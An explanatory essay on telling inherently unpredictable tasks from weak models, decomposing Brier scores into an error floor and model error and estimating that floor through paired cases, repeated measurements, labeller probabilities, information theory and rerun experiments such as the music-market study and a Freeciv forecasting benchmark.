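# Telling whether a task is unpredictable or the model is weak, before delegating decisions to AI

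## Why a task may be poorly predicted

Many ordinary decisions depend on predictions. A doctor judges how a patient will fare, a bank whether a borrower will repay, and a judge whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Organisations now give a growing share of this work to AI systems, from small statistical models to large language models, and some of the predictions are poor. Anyone deciding whether to rely on them needs to know whether a better model, more information or a person would improve them. It may be that none of these would. Passing a case to a human expert doesn't help if the expert would also do little better than chance.

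A bad score alone does not show whether a task is unpredictable or the model is weak. The demographic study *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports how well several machine-learning algorithms predicted individuals' ages at death from core sociodemographic facts. The best algorithm reached an R² of 0.013 on people outside the training data. (R² is 0 for a forecaster who guesses the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one.) Most of the predictions fell between 76 and 82. This result applies only to those algorithms using those facts, so it does not prove that lifespans are unpredictable. A doctor looking at a scan of an advanced tumour would have predicted some of the early deaths.

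### The two parts of a forecast's error

A forecaster's information set is everything the forecaster is allowed to use when forecasting. Among all cases that look identical on that information, the true probability p is the share in which the outcome occurs, so p depends on the information set.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the probability of each outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it ("kichwa" means head),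 while the uncertainty about the coin toss would remain.

To put numbers on this one needs a score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the true probability is p and the forecast is q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1−q)²; otherwise the penalty is q². The expected score is

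p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The forecast q appears only in the last term, so the forecaster cannot change p(1−p). That term is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Its average over all cases is the error floor, the lowest expected error any forecaster could reach with that information set. The last term, (q−p)², is the model error, the part above the floor, which a better model using the same information could remove. It is zero only when q equals p.

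This split is standard in statistics. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, call the two parts irreducible error and learning error, and point out that the split holds whether a prediction comes from machine learning, expertise or a mixture of the two. A human expert reading the same file as the algorithm therefore has the same floor. An expert whose error is reliably below that floor must be using information that is not in the file, and it is worth finding out what. The split also doesn't depend on squared error. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a general form, in which the expected score equals the dispersion of the outcomes plus the discrepancy between the forecast and the truth. The dispersion is a variance under squared error and an entropy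 under a logarithmic score.

### An example with pumps

A water utility that repairs broken pumps might want to predict whether each one will last another year. If 70% of the repaired pumps do, that figure is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the whole group. The simplest forecast is to give every pump a 70% chance.

Suppose at first that the forecaster has no information that distinguishes one repaired pump from another. A forecast of 50% for each pump has an expected Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 is the floor and (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04 is model error. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, the lowest possible with this information.

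Now someone supplies reports on water quality. Half the pumps stand in clean water, and 90% of those survive the year. The other half stand in gritty water, and only 50% of those survive. The floor is 0.09 for the clean-water pumps and 0.25 for the gritty-water pumps, which averages 0.17. A forecaster who has the reports but still forecasts 70% for every pump scores 0.21, as before, but 0.04 of that score now counts as model error because adding the reports to the information set lowered the floor.

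A model that made partial use of the reports might score 0.19, halfway from the base rate's score to the floor. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes dividing the improvement achieved by the improvement achievable, here one half, to measure how much a model can still gain from its existing inputs.

A calibration check cannot show that a forecaster ignored useful information, so it would not have revealed the neglected reports. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given 70% happen 70% of the time. The flat forecast of 70% is perfectly calibrated, and so is the forecast of 90% for clean water and 50% for gritty. A calibration check does catch the flat 50%. It would also catch a forecaster who gave 90% to a random half of the pumps and 50% to the others, since both halves would survive at a rate of 70%.

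Counting right and wrong answers is worse still. Without the water reports, the best yes-or-no prediction is "survives" every time, which is wrong for 30% of pumps. With the reports, that prediction is wrong for 10% of the clean-water pumps, and either prediction is wrong for half of the gritty-water pumps. The average is again 30%, so the reports don't improve the score, although a manager with a few spare pumps would want to know which sites have gritty water. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, notes for a course at Princeton, warn that the choice of score can change which model looks best. It can also make it look as if predictions can't improve when they can. If accuracy has stopped improving, a score that takes account of probabilities may still improve.

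### Where the error comes from

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-documented case of many people failing at one prediction task. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict how American children would be doing at age 15 from survey data collected between birth and age 9. To predict school grades, they had 12,942 pieces of information per child and could learn from 2,121 children whose grades were known. The best entry reached an R² of 0.19. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, picking many because their child had done much better or worse than the best entry predicted.

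Some of the surprises came from events after age 9. One boy, called Charles in the study, was attending an online school from the family dining room. By the term whose grades were being predicted, he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. The algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he reported 1.75. A girl's schooling was badly disrupted after her father died. No survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded either event, so for a forecast made at that age, they contribute to the error that no model could remove, whether or not they were truly random.

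Other facts existed at the time, but nobody had asked about them. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activity, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents let her use their address to get into a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Survey answers can also be too coarse. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, so her answer did not distinguish her from any other child who chose it. She said her mother ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out. Her grades averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

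Stories like these need some caution, because a family can nearly always find a reason for a surprising result once it is known, and an interview cannot show that the reason would have helped predict anyone else's result. To limit this problem, the team had each interview led by someone who did not know the grades or the prediction. The team did not find a short list of extra questions that it thought would have greatly improved the predictions, and the missing fact seemed to differ from child to child.

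A task may also be poorly predicted because the outcome is recorded or measured badly. Suppose the utility's staff enter the wrong result for one pump in ten. The recorded survival rate in clean water drops from 90% to 82%, the rate in gritty water stays at 50%, and the floor rises from 0.17 to about 0.20. Even someone who knew for certain which pumps would last could not score below 0.09 against those records. Charles's case is partly similar. His later grades were mostly As, so one bad term was a poor measure of how he was doing at school, and the algorithm's error would have been smaller against an average over several years.

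A worse problem is choosing the wrong outcome to predict. Narayanan and Salganik give the example of hiring, which raises the questions of what makes a good employee and whether performance reviews measure it. Similarly, predicting whether a pump will keep running all year won't identify one that runs but delivers half the water it should. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, observes that such a mistake does not widen the error bars, because every calculation is based on the assumption that the chosen variables are the right ones.

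A task may also be poorly predicted because the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, or has the right form but too few examples to learn from. *Where Does Prediction Error Come From When the Data Is Perfect?* adds a third cause, estimation methods that remain biased however large the sample. Drift also makes predictions worse. For example, a flu model fitted to data from before 2020 describes people who had not yet lived through covid-19.

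The most common problem is having too few examples, and adding information can make it worse. If the utility estimates a survival rate p from n past repairs, the expected squared error of the estimate is p(1−p)/n. With 200 repairs, 100 for each kind of water, this adds less than 0.002 to the floor of 0.17. If the utility then adds five more yes-or-no facts about each pump, none of which helps predict survival, there are 64 kinds of pump with about three past repairs each. Rates estimated from so few repairs are unreliable, and the expected score rises to about 0.22, which is worse than if the utility had forecast 70% for every pump.

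Good learning methods reduce this problem by pooling similar cases, but they cannot eliminate it. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the 12,942 inputs to 1,000 and allows them to interact only in pairs. The model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children.

### When the answer is fixed but too hard to compute

Apart from missing facts and relationships that are hard to learn, predictions can be poor because the forecaster has all the facts but cannot calculate the answer from them.

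The clearest case is the pseudorandom generator from cryptography, a program that stretches a short random key into a much longer string of bits. Once the key is chosen, the output is completely determined. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length) can tell the output from real coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can use the bits so far to predict the next one noticeably better than by guessing.

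Someone holding the key would score 0 on the next bit. Someone with an ordinary computer and no key cannot do appreciably better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. With unlimited computing power and a long enough stretch of output, the second person could try every possible key until one reproduced the string, and score 0 from then on, because the record already contained all the information needed. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) makes the same point about compression: the string has a very short description (the program and its key), but a tool such as gzip would hardly ever shrink it.

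By the definitions above, this is model error, because a better use of the same information would remove it. In practice it acts as a floor on error, since nobody can build the better model. However, it is only a conjecture, although a widely trusted one, that some generator defeats all polynomial-time algorithms. Constructions that only need to defeat weaker algorithms are better supported, and *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) lists several, including generators that look random to shallow circuits and to programs with little memory.

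Narayanan and Salganik assume that computation is not a limit on prediction, partly because they thought it unwise to bet against the ingenuity of machine-learning researchers. This assumption does little harm for grades or pumps, but it would be a bad one for tasks where the inputs determine the answer and the difficulty is in computing it, such as a long deduction or a very large simulation. In those tasks, a stronger model or more computing time may make it possible to predict what looked like noise, and collecting more data would be wasted effort.

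The usual remedies act on different parts of the error:

| Change | Error floor | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| More past cases | Stays the same | Falls |
| More inputs per case | Falls or stays the same | May rise, as there is more to learn |
| A more accurate record of the outcome | Usually falls | Usually falls, as the training data improve |
| A better learning method | Stays the same | Falls |
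| More computing power | Stays the same | Falls if computation was the obstacle |

"More data" can mean more cases or more inputs (the top two rows). Lundberg and colleagues note that adding both at once can raise or lower the total error.

### Whether "irreducible" describes the world or the task

People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the lowest achievable error is a property of the world or of how the problem was set up.

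Engineers often treat aleatoric uncertainty (which they spell "aleatory") as a fact about the world. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe it as a property of the structure under study, arising from natural variation in materials, dimensions and loads. They describe epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. In one of their examples, a structure's resistance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow normal distributions, the probability of failure is about 0.0027. More data would improve the estimates of those averages but would not make the structure safer.

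But 0.0027 applies to a structure drawn at random from a population. Once a particular beam is in place, its strength is a single number, which a test could narrow down. The variation in strength then counts as epistemic rather than aleatory, although the beam hasn't changed.

Even a coin toss, the textbook case of pure chance, is deterministic in the standard physical model. The coin obeys Newton's laws, and what seems random comes from small differences in how people launch it. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a coin-flipping machine, and a coin launched in exactly the same way landed the same way, according to Texas Public Radio's *the not so random coin toss* (2004). Diaconis and two colleagues later predicted that coins flipped by hand would land on the side they started from about 51% of the time, because of a slight wobble in flight. *Fair coins tend to land on the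 same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 48 people and 350,757 flips. The coins came up heads 50.0% of the time and landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time.

So the error floor for a coin toss depends on what the forecaster knows. With no information, it is 0.25. Knowing which side faced up at the start lowers it to about 0.2499, a negligible change. The same-side rate varied considerably between people, however. The most extreme flipper had a rate of 60.1% over 2,800 flips, and for that person's tosses, knowing the starting side lowers the floor to 0.24. For someone who has the machine and its settings, the floor is close to 0. None of these four numbers is a truer measure of a coin's unpredictability than the others.

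In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) take a pragmatic view, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman apply the same view to machine learning. In their example, two classes of objects overlap when a model has one measurement of each object, but separate cleanly when it has two. Adding the second measurement removes aleatory uncertainty and tends to add epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn. Adding the water reports had the same effect on predictions about the pumps.

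Even if the boundary is a matter of choice, drawing it matters when there are many cases, because ignorance about a probability makes their outcomes correlated, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out. For a single pump that needs a forecast now, it hardly matters whether the 70% is well established or a rough guess. But suppose the utility has 100 repaired pumps and 40 spares. If the survival rate is known to be 70% and the pumps fail independently, the chance of running out of spares within the year is about 1%. If the rate is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, each pump still has a 70% chance of surviving, but the chance of running out rises to nearly a quarter, because a low rate would affect every pump at once. Similarly, when an organisation lets one model settle thousands of cases, any mistake in the model's estimate of a probability recurs in all the cases that look alike.

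Bickford Smith and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that the two words have too much to do. In machine learning, they show, researchers have used "aleatoric" for the spread in the training data, for the spread in the data used for testing, for the uncertainty a model would have left after unlimited training, and for an estimate of that last quantity computed from the model as it stands. These can be very different numbers. Take a model that forecasts 90% for every pump, with no water reports. Going by its own forecasts, it should expect a Brier score of 0.09. The actual dispersion of the outcomes is 0.21, and the model will score 0.25. Anybody who took the 0.09 for the error floor would conclude that pumps are easy to predict and that this model predicts them well. (Methods for splitting up a model's own uncertainty have to contend with this gap.)

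One proposal is to begin with the decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the loss a decision-maker expects from the best action their beliefs allow. How much of it is reducible is well defined only after someone specifies the loss, the learning method and how new data will arrive. This takes more work than labelling uncertainty reducible or irreducible, but it explains why two competent people can disagree about which label fits the same model. They may have different data collection in mind.

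### The limit nobody can know, and the one a decision needs

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) take the point about information sets further than the other sources here. They would reserve "aleatoric" for the error that remains after researchers have measured the right inputs and the outcome perfectly and recovered the true relationship between them. Nobody can tell whether that stage has been reached, so in their view nobody can say how predictable an outcome ultimately is. They mention epigenetic data, which until recently no one could have collected on a useful scale. They also object to the wording of the interview study, saying that life outcomes are hard to predict from what researchers currently measure but may be trivial to predict one day.

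The central claim seems right, because however many models fail, there may be an input that none of them had. But this supports neither optimism nor pessimism, since a limit that nobody can know might also lie just below the present score. Part of the disagreement is about the word "irreducible". Lundberg and colleagues say explicitly that the definition of the task determines irreducible error and that changing the task can lower it. The remaining worry is that readers, particularly policymakers, may see the word and stop looking for better data.

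Someone with a decision to make can mostly ignore the ultimate limit on prediction, because only information available before the deadline can help. Suppose the utility must choose by Friday whether to put a repaired pump back into service. A water test takes a day, and a laboratory examination of the bearings takes six weeks. The relevant floor on Friday is 0.17, the floor with the water test, even if the laboratory examination could predict every failure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce, so what counts as epistemic depends on the equipment at hand.

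This reply works only if it considers all the information that could be obtained before the decision. If the pump can wait six weeks, the laboratory's findings should be considered, along with the cost of the delay. If an experienced mechanic can listen to the pump on Thursday, what the mechanic hears is also obtainable, even though it appears in no database. A manager deciding whether to fit sensors to every pump over the next ten years should consider much more information than is available on Friday. A statement that a task is near its limit of predictability should therefore give a date and list the information the forecaster could have had by then.

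It also needs an estimate of the floor, which is harder to get in practice than in the example, where the survival rates of 90% and 50% were given. A real utility would see a score of 0.25 and have to work out from its records how much of that any forecaster could have avoided.

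## Estimating the lowest error anyone could achieve

An error floor belongs to one exactly worded task, so the work starts with writing the task down. For the utility's pumps, the entry might look like this:

| To write down | For the pumps |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The pump runs for a year without needing another repair |
| Information set | The repair record and the water report, as they stand on Friday |
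| Time ahead | One year from the day the pump goes back into service |
| Score | Brier score |
| Base-rate forecast | 70% for every pump, which scores 0.21 |

A small change in a question's wording can greatly change the lowest achievable error. Suppose that 80% of the people in some group will have a child, and that first births are spread evenly over 16 years. A forecaster knows who will become a parent but not when. When asked whether each person will have a child, this forecaster scores 0, against 0.16 for the base-rate forecast of 80%. When asked when each parent's first child will arrive, the forecaster can do no better than name the middle of the period, and misses by four years on average. When asked whether a person's first child will arrive in one particular year, the forecaster barely beats the base-rate forecast of 5%, scoring 0.0469 against 0.0475.

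The base-rate forecast is on the list because a raw score means little without it. A Brier score of 0.0475 looks far better than 0.16, but a forecaster can get it by giving everyone the 5% base rate. Base-rate forecasts of rare events always get low Brier scores. The gap between the base-rate score and the floor matters because it is the most that skill can improve the score.

### Comparing cases that should turn out alike

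One way to estimate the floor without a model is to measure how often paired cases have different outcomes. If two cases have the same true probability p of success and their outcomes are independent, one succeeds and the other fails with probability 2p(1−p). Half of that is p(1−p), the Brier floor for those cases. When p varies from pair to pair, half the average probability of disagreement is still the average floor.

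Suppose the utility often installs two repaired pumps side by side. The two pumps have different outcomes 18% of the time in clean water and 50% of the time in gritty water, which comes to 34% over all sites. The floor is half of that, or 0.17. The utility can calculate it by counting how often the outcomes differ, without knowing that water quality matters.

The estimate needs a lot of pairs. With 100 pairs, the 95% range for the floor runs from about 0.12 to 0.22, which includes the base-rate score of 0.21, so the utility couldn't tell whether any model could beat the base rate. With 1,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 0.155 to 0.185.

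The estimate also assumes that the forecaster knows everything the two pumps have in common. Neighbouring pumps share their water, but they may also share an installer, a depth and an unreliable power line. If the forecaster knows nothing about power lines, the lowest error it could achieve is higher than half the disagreement rate.

Events that affect both pumps after the forecast cause a worse problem. Suppose pumps in gritty water fail only when there is a surge of sand, a surge ruins both pumps at a site, and half the gritty sites get one each year. Gritty pairs would then never disagree, so the overall disagreement rate would drop to 9% and the estimated floor to 0.045. But nobody can tell on installation day which sites will get a surge, so the true floor for a forecast made that day is still 0.17. In general, half the disagreement rate equals the floor minus the covariance between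 the two outcomes, and every later shock that hits both contributes to that covariance.

Poor matching instead makes the estimated floor too high. If the two cases really have probabilities p₁ and p₂, half their disagreement rate exceeds their average floor by (p₁−p₂)²/2. Pairing pumps at random from across the region would give 0.21, the base-rate score, and make the water reports look useless. Even neighbouring pumps differ in ways a forecaster could know about, such as age or the mechanic's notes, and the true floor for a forecaster with those facts may be below 0.17.

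These two errors can cancel, so a plausible answer doesn't prove that the matching was good. One check is to compare pumps installed at the same site in different years. They don't share the same year's surges, so if they disagree much more often than pumps installed together, later shocks are probably hiding some of the randomness. (The site may also have changed in between, which would have the same effect.)

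### Measuring the same outcome twice

Part of the lowest achievable error may come from how people record the outcome. Suppose each record of a numerical outcome is the real value plus a random error that nobody can foresee. The measurement's reliability is the share of the variance in the records that comes from real differences, and no forecaster can get an R² above that share against those records. If someone measures everything twice and the two errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of measurements, called test-retest reliability, equals that share. For example, if two readings of each pump's flow, taken a day apart, correlate at 0.8, even someone who knew every pump's real flow could not get an R² above 0.8.

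The cap helps rule out measurement error as the only explanation for a bad score. The best entry in the Fragile Families Challenge reached an R² of 0.19 for school grades. Even if the reliability of the reported grades were as low as 0.6 (an invented figure), the entry would have reached less than a third of the cap, so measurement error alone could not explain the result.

Repetition also works for yes-or-no records. If clerks enter the wrong result for one pump in ten, two clerks working independently will disagree on about 18% of the pumps. Half of that is 0.09, the limit that such errors set in the earlier example.

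All of this assumes that the errors are independent. The estimated reliability will be too high if a meter reads high on both days, because the shared error makes the readings agree, and too low if the flow really changed between readings. A forecaster can also beat the cap by learning to predict the errors, for instance by noticing that one depot's meters always read high, but this improves the score without improving anyone's knowledge of the pumps.

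### Averaging probabilities instead of answers

If the score is the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, the floor is known as the Bayes error. The best answer for a case with probability p is whichever outcome is likelier, and it is wrong with probability p or 1−p, whichever is smaller. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, propose collecting a probability cᵢ for each of n cases and averaging the smaller parts:

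estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1−cᵢ).

For the pumps this gives (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.30, as before. Averaging cᵢ(1−cᵢ) gives the Brier floor of 0.17. Both calculations use only the probabilities, so a hospital could run them on its doctors' stated confidence without releasing any patient's records. If the probabilities are exact, 1,000 cases are enough to estimate the Bayes error to within about two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

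Exact probabilities are hard to get, so a common substitute is to ask many people a yes-or-no question and use the share who say yes. CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, has answers from about 50 people for each picture. But these shares are noisy, and the noise biases the estimate downwards. Suppose people in general are evenly split on a picture, so that its true contribution to the Bayes error is 0.5. Two labellers will agree half the time, which makes the picture look certain, so the average estimated contribution is only 0.25. With ten labellers it is about 0.38, and with 50 about 0.44.

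Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if you also know from a reliable source which answer is more likely for each case. The estimate is then the average share of labellers who gave the less likely answer. The Brier floor is easier to correct, by multiplying the average of cᵢ(1−cᵢ) by m/(m−1), where m is the number of labellers per case. With two labellers, this again gives half the disagreement rate.

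The size of the bias depends on how many cases are close calls. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for clear-cut cases but only 1/√m for those near 50%. For CIFAR-10H, this lowers the upper bound on the bias from 0.557, which is no guarantee at all, to 0.00276. The improvement matters less in this example than it seems to, because the calculation assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the error rate of a good image classifier. Since the estimate can't be negative, under that assumption it can't fall short of the Bayes error by more than 0.0005 on average anyway.

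A second problem is that the labellers may have faced a different task from the people who produced the original labels. When Ishida and colleagues compared a strong image classifier with their estimated minimum error for CIFAR-10H, the classifier's error was lower. They first suspected that it had overfitted to the test pictures, but its error was also below the minimum on a fresh test set. The discrepancy arose because the original labels came from people who had searched for pictures of, say, a frog before the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the 50 labellers saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. When the team tested the classifier against answers drawn from those 50 labellers, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it. On a similar set of clothing pictures, the estimated minimum was 3.48% and a standard classifier's error was 3.85%, which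 leaves little room for improvement.

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating such labels isn't enough to repair them. If two classes are equally common and a perfect classifier could always tell them apart, a label of 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true one is 0. The forecast of 70% for every pump has the same fault, and gives a Brier floor of 0.21 instead of 0.17.

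Their remedy is isotonic calibration, which needs only that the labels put the cases in the right order. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the cases by their labels, and note one actual outcome (1 or 0) for each.
2. Find the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities that comes closest to those outcomes in squared error. In practice this means averaging neighbouring cases wherever the outcomes run against the order.
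3. Put the new probabilities into the formula above.

As the number of cases grows, the result approaches the true Bayes error, provided that the order is right. Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so the team tested the method by adding label errors at known rates and checking whether the estimate rose by the right amount. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, an older method that fits a single S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most of the six datasets. Beta calibration, which also fits a curve, did much worse on several of them, including both image datasets. The choice of method therefore matters, and a user with no known answer to check against might not notice a bad choice.

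Both teams also applied their methods to a real decision, whether the machine-learning conference ICLR accepts a paper. Ishida and colleagues turned the reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated a Bayes error of between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. These figures estimate the lowest error achievable by someone who has already seen the reviewers' scores. They don't measure how well anyone could predict the decision from the paper alone, which is the task an author or an AI reviewer would face.

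Using votes has a more basic problem when the task is to forecast future events. The share of people who call a picture a frog is, by definition, the chance that the next person will call it a frog, but the share of mechanics who expect a pump to survive is not the chance that it will. If a pump has a 60% chance of surviving and all 50 mechanics know it, all 50 will say "survives", and the formula will treat the pump's survival as certain. Asking the mechanics for probabilities works better, though the probabilities still need checking against outcomes. If the mechanics overlook something relevant, even calibrated probabilities only give the lowest error achievable with what the mechanics know, which may be well above the lowest error achievable with everything in the file.

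### Measuring the floor as information

The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log q when an event given probability q happens, also has a floor. It is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the forecaster has the information. The score of the base-rate forecast is the plain entropy. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which is the most that any forecaster can gain from the information set.

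Logarithms to base 2 give scores in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The base-rate forecast for the pumps scores 0.88 bits. With the water reports, the lowest achievable score is 0.73 bits, the average of 0.47 for clean water and 1 for gritty. The reports can therefore improve the score by at most 0.15 bits per pump, however good the model is.

Fano's inequality converts conditional entropy into a lower bound on the error rate. In its simple form, with M possible outcomes and H bits of remaining uncertainty, a forecaster must be wrong at least (H−1)/log₂M of the time. With 16 possible outcomes and 3 bits of remaining uncertainty, at least half the answers will be wrong. With two outcomes, H is at most 1, so the simple bound is never above zero and is useless. In a sharper form for two outcomes, a coin that lands heads as often as the forecaster is wrong must have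 at least H bits of entropy. Fano's inequality can rule out some claims of high accuracy, but the lowest achievable error may be higher than the bound. For the pumps, the sharper bound is 21%, while the true minimum is 30%.

Mutual information can also show how predictability changes with the time ahead. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, calls this curve the forecastability profile. The underlying identity isn't new, and Catt credits it to earlier work on climate prediction. For a simple series in which each value is φ times the last one plus random noise, the forecastability h steps ahead is −½ ln(1−φ²ʰ), in natural units (one is about 1.44 bits). With φ = 0.3 it is 0.047 one step ahead and below 0.005 two steps ahead, so there is almost nothing to predict after the first step. With φ = 0.95 it is 1.16 one step ahead and 0.22 ten steps ahead.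 (Catt's text puts the second figure above 0.5, which does not fit the formula.)

Forecastability need not fall steadily as forecasts reach further ahead. In Catt's example of a monthly series with a yearly pattern, the forecastability from the latest value alone is 0.14 one month ahead, about 0.0004 six months ahead and 0.49 a year ahead. The best possible forecast therefore explains about a quarter of the variance (R²) next month, less than a thousandth in six months and over 60% in a year. An analyst who tried longer and longer forecasts and stopped at the first failure would miss the forecast a year ahead, which is the easiest of the three. A companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), therefore recommends listing every time ahead at which forecastability exceeds some useful minimum, instead of looking for a single cut-off. It also notes that a new input may extend the list.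 For example, an indicator that runs seven months ahead of the series could make some of the months in between predictable.

These quantities are much harder to estimate from real records than to define. Conditional entropy depends on how outcomes vary among cases with the same inputs, and with many inputs hardly any two cases are the same. If the utility recorded 20 yes-or-no facts about each pump, there would be over a million possible kinds of pump, and nearly every one of its 200 repaired pumps would be the only one of its kind. A naive calculation would show no variation within any kind and estimate the lowest achievable error as zero. Better methods compare each case with its nearest neighbours, but they rely on near neighbours having similar probabilities, and with many inputs even the nearest neighbour may be far away.

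Catt considers the estimates practical for a single series of at least 200 values, using at most the three most recent values as inputs. With richer inputs, estimating the lowest achievable error may be as hard as building the forecasting model. Shuffling the data to break any link between past and future shows how much apparent information arises by chance, which guards against mistaking noise for a pattern. Shuffling doesn't help if the process changes, because an estimate based on old data then no longer applies.

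Catt reports that across more than 42,000 series, estimated forecastability tracked how well ordinary methods performed. For five of six types of series (monthly, yearly and so on), its rank correlation with forecast error was between −0.41 and −0.72. A correlation of this size is enough to sort series into easier and harder ones, but not to determine whether the utility's floor is 0.17 or 0.12. Catt's claim that forecastability can be measured before building any model is true only in a limited sense, because the estimator relies on its own assumptions about which cases are alike.

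In practice, the estimates are most useful as upper and lower limits on the lowest achievable error. Any forecaster's average error over enough new cases is an upper limit on the lowest error achievable with the same information. Extrapolating the errors of models trained on increasing amounts of data can tighten that limit. Lower limits are rarer and usually need some form of repetition.

### Running a small world many times

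Repetition is easiest when researchers can restart the same world. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with an online music market. It offered 48 songs by little-known bands, according to *Of Songs and Men*, a later analysis, and 14,341 people took part. They could listen to songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose independently, while others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

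Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and a random sample of the same population, so any difference between the worlds' final rankings came from who happened to arrive, in what order, and what they happened to choose. No study of the songs or the public's taste could have predicted that difference. The team measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between every pair of worlds, which is similar to counting how often paired pumps disagree. If a song took 1% of downloads in one world, 3% in another and 8% in a third, its unpredictability would be the average of 2, 7 and 5 points, or about 4.7 points.

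Different songs became popular in different worlds. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Influence was stronger in the second experiment because the page listed the songs in order of downloads. Quality still mattered somewhat (the best songs rarely did poorly), so the lowest achievable error was below the base-rate error but well above zero. Market shares would vary a little between any two groups of visitors, so the researchers needed a group that chose independently to distinguish the effect of social influence from chance differences between samples. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* describes four such experiments, with 27,267 participants in all.

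The lowest achievable error depends on the exact task, including what the forecaster already knows. A later paper, *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009), used the same data to predict the winning songs and their market shares from the first part of each world's history. Early downloads already reflect much of the luck, so the lowest achievable error is smaller once the forecaster has seen them. A music company that can wait a week before choosing which bands to promote has an easier prediction task than one that must choose on release day.

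The market's design also affects how predictable success is. In simulations based on the experiment, *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) found that listing songs by downloads made success much less predictable, while a ranking that takes into account how well songs perform added almost no unpredictability. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) proves that in a mathematical model of such a market, the best song almost surely takes the whole market when songs are listed by quality. So social influence doesn't by itself make a market unpredictable. These results come from models of listeners, and a real company would first have to find out which songs are best. But they show that whoever controls a process can sometimes reduce the lowest achievable error by changing the process.

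### Replaying a strategy game

A computer game allows many more reruns than a website with human visitors. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) is a benchmark that uses Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. Computer players play each game to turn 60. A language model then reads a report on the state of the world and forecasts what will happen 30 to 210 turns later, such as how many cities a civilisation will have. The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, drawn from 11 worlds.

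For nine models that the team examined closely, the average Brier score on the yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150 turns, then fell to 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so no floor can be higher than that. At least 0.037 of the error at 150 turns was therefore model error, however random the game is. The models had understood the reports, since they scored close to 0 on questions about what the reports contained. (They were of the GPT-5.1 generation, and newer models may do better.)

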